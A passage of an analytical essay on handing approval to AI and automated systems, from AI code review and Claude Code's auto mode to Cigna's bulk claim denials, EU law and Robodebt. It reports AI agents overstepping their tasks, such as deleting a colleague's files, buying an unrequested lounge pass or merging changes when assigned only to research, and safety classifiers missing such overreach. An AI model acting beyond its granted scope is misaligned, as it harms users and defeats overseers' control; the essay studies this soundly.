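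Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, argues that people should discuss the purpose and design of code before it is written instead of reviewing it afterwards. This would preserve some shared understanding, because colleagues would still have to agree on what they are building, but it wouldn't show them where the finished code departs from the plan.

### Automatic approval as a product

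Other companies can now buy this kind of delegation. On 1 September 2026 GitHub, the largest host of shared code, let its AI assistant Copilot approve changes. The power is off by default, but administrators can turn it on for a whole company or a single codebase (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Every Copilot review now also includes an opinion on whether the change is ready to approve, and a hurried reviewer may simply follow it even when the setting is off.

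In its research preview, Anthropic's Code Review only posted comments, which Anthropic said "don't approve or block" a change. KBY Technologies' *Claude Ship* (2026) reports that a new set of Anthropic tools, released as a beta on 24 November, can also approve changes under a policy file if the team allows it. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) presents the tools as a response to the queue of changes waiting for review.

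Using GitHub's setting or Anthropic's policy file is a declared reassignment, since somebody has to switch automatic approval on. It is less clear how much evidence a team should have first. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports that Customer.io, a marketing software company, had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes. By the 3/n bound, the incident rate for such changes is below 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If one in 1,000 changes caused an incident under human review, an AI reviewer with twice that rate would still have a 37% chance of causing no incidents in 500 changes.

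Some teams may also be judged on how much they automate. VirtusLab's *Policy-based auto-approval*, a guide for software teams, sets a target of at least 60% automatic approval. A risk classifier trained on the company's own past incidents decides which changes qualify. Such a target could tempt engineers to split their work into smaller pieces that each look safe. Some of this might be an improvement, since small changes are often easier to test and undo. But ten harmless-looking pieces can add up to one risky change that nobody has assessed as a whole. A classifier that scored related changes together would make it harder to get a risky change approved in pieces.

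## Who decides when an AI agent's steps are approved automatically?

An agent may delete files, run commands or contact other systems before anyone reviews the code change it wrote. To control those steps, a person has to intervene while the agent works, usually by answering permission prompts, which are requests to approve an action before the agent takes it. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code showed such a prompt by default before running a command or modifying a file.

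A single instruction can lead to many permission prompts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. The study also used an AI model to classify who made each decision in the transcripts. By that classification, people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Permission prompts therefore mostly concern execution decisions, which people have already largely left to the agent.

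Claude Code's settings give that authority to different parties:

| Setting | Who settles a routine action | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual prompts | The user, one action at a time | Refuse any action beforehand |
| Standing permission ("don't ask again") | A rule the user set earlier | Interrupt the agent, or withdraw the rule |
| Auto mode | Fixed rules and an AI classifier | Interrupt the agent, or decide after repeated blocks |
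| Bypassed prompts | The agent | Interrupt the agent |

Only manual prompts make the user an approval layer for every such action. The other settings leave her only a veto over routine actions.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops working.

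Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

This is plausible, but interruptions are a weak measure of supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps pass without intervening. At ten actions per turn, they interrupt about once every 110 actions. Some interruptions have little to do with oversight. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic adds that experienced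 users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Heavy users are also self-selected. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. Suppose one new user in ten is an enthusiast who approves everything automatically in 40% of sessions, and the others do so in 18%, giving an average of about 20% for new users. If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average doubles without anyone changing their behaviour. Following the same people over time would separate this effect from growing trust.

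The other explanation is fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Among those who answered the questions on permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents, which fits Anthropic's interpretation. But 40.2% said they let agents run with little monitoring, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers, so the same person may supervise one task closely and another hardly at all. Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may come from habit or a deadline.

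Code review records provide similar evidence. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient toward all code. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. If the agents improved, careful reviewers would also have approved more changes and found less to comment on.

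### How auto mode works

Auto mode gives routine approvals to software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users were accepting 93% of permission prompts anyway. The new system handles an action as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. For most other actions, a classifier makes a quick check against the user's instructions and a list of prohibited kinds of action, such as irreversible deletion. If it finds no problem, the action goes ahead.
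3. If the quick check raises a concern, the classifier examines the action at more length and then allows or blocks it.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask a person.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. By adding the longer examination, the company cut needless blocks by about 95% and accepted that more overreaching actions would get through.

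With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between roughly 9% and 30%. The cases also exclude overreach that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

Whether 17% is good depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off approval prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads every request carefully. It says auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

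### Auto mode becomes the default

By August 2026 Anthropic was more confident. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most of its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In late October the company began extending this default to most of its other Claude apps. The supplier had declared this reassignment, so an organisation that had never set a default could find that its employees no longer approved their agents' actions, even though nobody there had decided on the change.

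The main new evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on code in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused these requests 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Testers refused about 17% of the requests that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

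Because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous, they could measure how often testers caught it, which an acceptance rate can't show. This detection rate, d in the cost rule, was about 0.14. The testers might have been more careful if their own work had been at stake. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so 89% may be too high for ambiguous cases.

Keeping the testers as a second check behind auto mode would have made almost no difference. They refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so the total caught would have risen from 937 to 943.

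Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out sessions that were never flagged. If the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share of flagged auto-mode sessions with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

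Many users had already stopped approving individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts bypassed, and auto mode would add a check that those sessions lacked. The remaining users approved 97% of prompts, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Plans are closer to the decisions people still make themselves, and they come up less often.

That difference helps explain why Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The advice seems at odds with the company's own tests, in which testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. It makes sense if people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to many small ones, which the plan rejections suggest but don't prove.

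Some engineers already let some of an agent's steps be approved automatically and review others themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who returns to checking each action by hand when a session touches production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

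The independent developer Willison (2026) accepted that a classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security results.

### Limits that the user never stated

An outside test in November gave less favourable results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic approval in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks with deliberately vague instructions. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files as well, and the automatic checker approves the deletion.

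| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Same actions re-checked with the limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20% |

For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. More capable models did not reliably do better. When the experimenters stated the limits, the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions, and in 384 new runs the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

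These miss rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary work because the tasks were vague. The experimenters also derived the limits from the answer key, whereas a real user may forget one. But the result shows that a person approving steps contributes knowledge the checker lacks. She may know that the files belong to a colleague, and no checker can apply a limit that only she knows. If she hands over approval without stating that limit, the agent decides whose files to delete.

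Writing the rules in advance is harder than it sounds. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to participants, including all seven overreaching ones, of which they blocked 53.9%.

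A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since all but a few participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight. Even so, when a system refers doubtful actions to a person, how well it protects her depends on how well she judges them.

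### Who approved the code at Bashi AI?

A company can also lose track of who made a decision. Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software, was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects its customers' data. It relied on separation of duties, the rule that a second person must approve each change. From 3 October 2026, its GitHub settings required every change to the main code to be approved from an account other than the author's.

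In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) checked how this worked in practice. He was the company's technical lead and directed many Claude Code sessions, which acted through his GitHub account. Between 3 and 16 October, the company merged 263 changes into the main code, not counting automatic software updates. All of them met the rule, but 71 (27%) were approved only by an agent acting under Manji's name.

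Manji made some of these 71 approval decisions himself and had an agent pass them on. He left the others to agents that reviewed the code. He kept no record of which were which, and GitHub stored both kinds as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

Separation of duties works only if a different person acts through each account. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change showed signs that an agent had helped write it. One agent could therefore have written the code and another approved it, while GitHub showed an engineer and his manager. The rule is meant to bring in someone with separate knowledge and a separate reputation to lose, which a second copy of the same model doesn't have.

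Engineers' accounts approved the other 192 merges, but agents were involved in those too. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the code and drafted the review, and then the engineer checked their findings and decided. The engineer still made the decision, but it covered only the problems the agents noticed. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that someone first fixed a misleading figure. GitHub counted these as full approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. Some other merges during the study bypassed the approval rule.

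Manji proposes several remedies:

- Give agents their own accounts, and count only approvals from named people.
- Let only people change the settings that enforce the rule.
- Record which agent session took each action and on whose decision, in a form that the agent can't write itself.
- State what an approval means, for example that the reviewer checked the agents' findings, not that she read every line.
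- Put conditions in a request for changes, which holds up the merge, instead of in the text of an approval.

Written instructions were a poor substitute for technical controls. In August, an agent assigned only to research and report merged two changes. Technical controls fully enforced only three of the 45 standing corrections the company wrote for its agents.

Separate accounts would let an auditor see whether a person or an agent had submitted an approval, but not whether the person had thought about the request. A busy manager could still click through 71 requests in a few minutes. The company had not adopted separate accounts three days after the study ended, so their effect is unknown. The study also covers one team of three, and its author directed the agents. But other companies can have the same problem without noticing it, since their records would look equally orderly.

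### Keeping the decision about production

A person can delegate most of the work to AI agents and still keep a clear decision for herself. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice's platform for tasks such as scheduling, payroll and note-taking. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built it alone. One agent wrote the code and separate agents reviewed it.

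The operator approved the plan for each feature and tried the result on a private test version. Nothing entered production without her explicit approval, and the agents had no access to production data. She also decided which lessons the agents could carry into later sessions. Unlike a person answering permission prompts, she made a few decisions about things she could judge, such as whether a scheduling page worked as she intended.

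She was much less able to judge what she couldn't see. Some monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had occurred, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 100 checks should run, 90 return a result and 89 pass, the report shows a pass rate of 99%, although only 89 of the 100 are known to have passed.

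In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running task as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. The operator had kept authority over new code, but this monitor could act on the live system without her approval.

She responded to such failures by deliberately recreating known faults and confirming that the relevant checks caught them. Ferris and Bonilla later compared her checks with four outside security references and found that they covered 69 of 84 items. They don't conclude that the platform was secure, and a single case without a comparison can't show that her method reduced defects. As on the Claude Code team, the reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code.

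## Does a person who must still sign off still decide?

A person who signs off on a machine's recommendations keeps formal authority over them, but she has real authority only if she would refuse a wrong one. Counting her refusals isn't enough to tell whether she would. Suppose software gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and two supervisors each overrule it ten times. One corrects eight wrong decisions and overturns two right ones, which leaves four errors. The other overrules at random, correcting one wrong decision and overturning nine right ones, which leaves 18 errors, compared with 10 if she had approved everything.

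Telling these supervisors apart requires knowing the right answers. Offices seldom have them, but researchers can give people cases with known answers and see which recommendations they overrule.

### Recruiters with better and worse software

Athey and her colleagues' model implies that people have less reason to make an effort when AI decides more. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua tested the related idea that people who keep the final say will check less if the AI advising them is better. Each of 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real participants in an international skills survey that had measured their maths, so Dell’Acqua knew which decisions were right.

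He randomly assigned the recruiters to software of different quality and told them how accurate it was. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The results cover the other 32 applications and adjust for differences between recruiters.

| Software | Recruiters' decisions that were right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 seconds |
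| Right 75% of the time | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Right over 99% of the time | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% software spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% software. But recruiters with the 85% software worked about as long as those without any, so the experiment doesn't show that good software made people lazier than working without it. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also took account of recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker software scored higher, and the difference was at the edge of statistical significance.

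Dell'Acqua explains the difference in time with a simple model in which a recruiter checks an application only if the software leaves enough doubt to justify the effort. Suppose checking always reveals the right answer, and she finds it worthwhile only when the risk of error is above 10%. She checks everything and makes no mistakes if the software is right 85% of the time, but checks nothing and gets 8% wrong if it is right 92% of the time. The more accurate software leads to worse decisions, though it also saves her employer the time she would have spent checking.

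The title's image of someone asleep at the wheel describes only part of the result. Recruiters with the 85% software would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Even those who knew that their software was almost always right departed from it in about 15% of cases, and these departures account for nearly all of their mistakes. They had real authority but often used it to overrule good advice.

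### Radiologists and a second opinion

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem among 227 radiologists who diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, then compared the diagnoses with the combined judgment of five chest specialists.

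The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. The estimates improved their diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. Having the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, also improved their diagnoses.

On average, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. In the researchers' model, a radiologist who combines the evidence correctly gives the AI's evidence and her own a weight of 1 each. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence an estimated weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease has a 50% chance of being present, and independent evidence from the AI favours it by nine to one. She should raise her estimate to 90%, but with a weight of 0.26 she raises it only to about 64%.

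The radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it had examined the same X-ray. If a radiologist and the AI both react to the same shadow, the AI's agreement is weaker evidence than she thinks. The researchers estimate that this mistake would lead radiologists to revise their opinion in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should handle each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. They looked at one kind of lung abnormality and assumed a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should handle almost every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should read about half the cases, most of them without the AI's estimate. Having a person review the AI's recommendation, which sign-off rules usually require, was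 seldom the best option.

If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should be shown the AI's estimate in many more cases, so training might change this result. The AI was a 2019 model that used only the image, and the five specialists' opinion is not a confirmed diagnosis. AI support increased detection in the MASAI trial, but there the software also selected which scans got a second reader, which is closer to the division of work that Agarwal and colleagues recommend.

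### Effort, image and AI-written text

In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, yet made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the uncertain ones to people. Showing those people the AI's prediction had almost no further benefit.

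Under this policy, a person would never see a mistake that the system made with high confidence, so an organisation that adopted it would still need to check a sample of the automated cases.

People may also overrule a machine to look independent. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 85% of the time and no worker was more accurate alone. Every worker did better with the AI's help, but only 24.7% were then more accurate than the AI. That share fell to 18.5% when a human resources specialist could see how much each worker relied on the AI. An employer that treats frequent overruling as proof of diligence could therefore get more overruling and worse decisions.

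With language models, the person often approves a text instead of a yes-or-no recommendation. Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described colleagues and employers using generative AI to save time and keep up with competitors. Some had sent AI-written messages without a glance, and a few had embarrassed themselves by doing so. AI also brought them more irrelevant applications to read, which used up some of the time it saved. These interviews can't show how often people send messages unchecked.

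Anthropic's testers approved most of an AI agent's dangerous commands, which is the opposite of the radiologists' mistake. One reason may be that reading X-rays is the radiologists' profession and each case was a separate problem, whereas the testers saw long runs of harmless requests.

### Can people lose the skill they need to check?

A reviewer can keep her veto but lose the ability to recognise when to use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, from Poland, with direct evidence that doctors become less skilled after using AI.

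In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, without the software. They found at least one in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months or so afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

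The clinics had become much busier over the same period. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of the heavier workload.

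Another of their figures supports Osmani's explanation. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which was also lower than the rate before its introduction, although this difference could be chance. If the software helps doctors find growths, a lower rate even when they used it suggests that something else had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that exposure to AI made doctors worse when they worked without it, which would also make AI look more useful than it is in trials that compare colonoscopies with and without it.

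Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so it is unclear whether patients were worse off.

A Norwegian trial reached a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

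| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days. But the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed their last colonoscopies about two years after joining the trial, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period.

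In a letter with the same main title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. If the software reliably finds growths, a doctor may get less practice at searching for them and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. This does no harm as long as she can still cope when the software fails. They recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. Practice on a simulator would avoid withholding useful software from patients.

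In their published reply, Budzyń and two of his colleagues call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials. The two studies together don't establish that AI causes a lasting loss of skill. Still, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes should find out whether they can, because signatures and counts of overruled suggestions don't measure that ability.

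### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described how doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, signed refusals to pay for tests and treatments. A system called PxDx checked whether Cigna covered the procedure on each claim for the patient's listed diagnosis. If it didn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign a batch of denials without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

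Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical file in that time, so the doctors could not have exercised real authority over individual claims. Even the Israeli officer who described approving Lavender's targets reported spending longer, about 20 seconds on each.

Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly inexpensive procedures and matches codes without using AI. The company also said the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. But a denial can leave the patient with the bill. One man in ProPublica's report owed about $350 for a vitamin D test that his doctor had ordered.

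The matching rule might still be accurate. Hospital laboratories also use such rules, but they test them against known answers and send unusual results to a person. Cigna's doctors instead denied the unusual claims in bulk. According to ProPublica, the company expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. As with YouTube's removals, so few appeals would be weak evidence of how many denials were wrong.

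The doctors' signatures appeared to meet the requirement in many states that a doctor review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna therefore had less need to defend PxDx openly as an automated rule and publish its error rate.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed. The patients' insurance plans said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge was not persuaded that letting PxDx decide was consistent with that wording. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna had handled the patients' insurance claims.

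### When human involvement counts in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may use such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, they can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

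Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation has an incentive to avoid the restriction by having a person sign off. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court made this harder by treating the credit score itself as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never objects.

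The ruling leaves open what "strongly" means. A bank whose staff depart from the score in 30% of cases might fall outside the ruling, even if they do so at random. Staff at another bank might examine every file carefully and still nearly always agree with the score because it is accurate. Counting disagreements can't show which bank's staff exercise judgment, for the same reason that it can't distinguish the two supervisors.

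Under guidance from EU data protection authorities, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer needs both the authority and the competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach to Uber, which had blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their role had been much more than symbolic.

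Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

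Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how accurate their software was and could ignore it, which would meet several of the article's conditions. They still made more mistakes than the 85%-accurate software would have made alone.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. As with other layered checks, the second person adds little if both misread the same blurred photograph. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses.

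In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act and the GDPR. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to apply from August 2026, but the proposal would delay them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It would also reword Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Companies would then have less reason to keep human reviewers, whether those reviewers do some good or only sign off.

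Britain has moved in the same direction. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone doesn't exempt it from these safeguards.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight of these algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He objects that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them, since they can't reliably tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise justify.

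Suppose a welfare agency wants to use fraud-detection software that wrongly flags one in ten honest claimants. Politicians might reject the software on its own but accept it if a caseworker must approve each flag. If caseworkers overturn only a tenth of the false flags, 9% of honest claimants will still be accused of fraud, and the approval requirement will have contributed to this by making the software acceptable to politicians.

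Green proposes that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it should also have to present evidence that the oversight works. The public or its representatives would review this case before the agency could go ahead.

A defender of oversight rules could point to cases where human discretion helped. The suppliers in Costello and colleagues' experiment had fewer missed payments when they could adjust a model's credit limits. Green's proposal would allow this arrangement because evidence supports it. The radiologists' results would count against requiring a doctor to review every AI estimate, at least for that task and software.

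A more practical objection is that reviewing an institution's plans can become as much a formality as signing its decisions. Knight Capital's chief executive, for example, signed a misworded certificate about his company's trading controls without noticing the mistake. Testing also takes time, and delay does harm if the existing human decisions are worse than the software's. Green's proposal is still better than requiring only a signature, because it requires a result that somebody can check.

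### Who takes the blame?

Signing off can make a person responsible even when it gives her little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that when the system fails, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

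One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. She argues that attention to the pilots' errors obscured automation's role, including the loss of flying skills among pilots who rarely flew by hand.

A later case fits her argument. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

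One reply is that responsibility gives people a reason to pay attention. The safety driver could have braked if she had been watching the road. But responsibility only helps when the person has enough time and information to act. Threatening a Cigna doctor with penalties for careless denials might have made her want to read the files, but she could not have read them in 1.2 seconds each. Her employer would have had to give her fewer claims or more time.

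Blame doesn't always fall on the last person involved. Knight Capital paid the penalty for its faulty router, and the patients in California sued Cigna. Utah has gone further for Doctronic's prescription renewals by agreeing not to enforce its conduct rules against a doctor who only lends her name. This protects the doctor from taking the blame for the system's failures, but it also removes one of her few remaining reasons to look at the prescription.

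## When do institutions take authority back?

An institution can take decisions back from an automated system by restoring an approval layer, lowering a risk threshold or switching the system off. Meta's RADAR has rules that do some of this when a runbook has a bad record. Without such a rule, someone with the power to undo the handover has to conclude that it was a mistake. YouTube was sending work back to human reviewers within months of losing them in 2020. The Australian government took more than four years to stop a welfare scheme, even though its own staff had found the scheme's central calculation unreliable before the scheme began.

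### How Robodebt removed the human check

Australia adjusts many welfare payments to what a person earns each fortnight. To find overpayments, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with the yearly totals employers reported to the tax office. Compliance officers used to investigate the mismatches. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which reprints the official inquiry's overview. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the mismatch, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

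Robodebt, as the new scheme became known, removed this work in two steps. From July 2015, officers still handled cases, but they could raise a debt from the tax office's figures without confirming them with the employer or the recipient. In 2016 an online system took over most of the process, with a limited release in July and full use from September. Recipients now had to disprove the figures, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase.

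The government planned to act on 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. It expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### The averaging error

If a recipient didn't explain a mismatch, or confirmed the yearly total, the software spread that total evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had reported, often the whole year.

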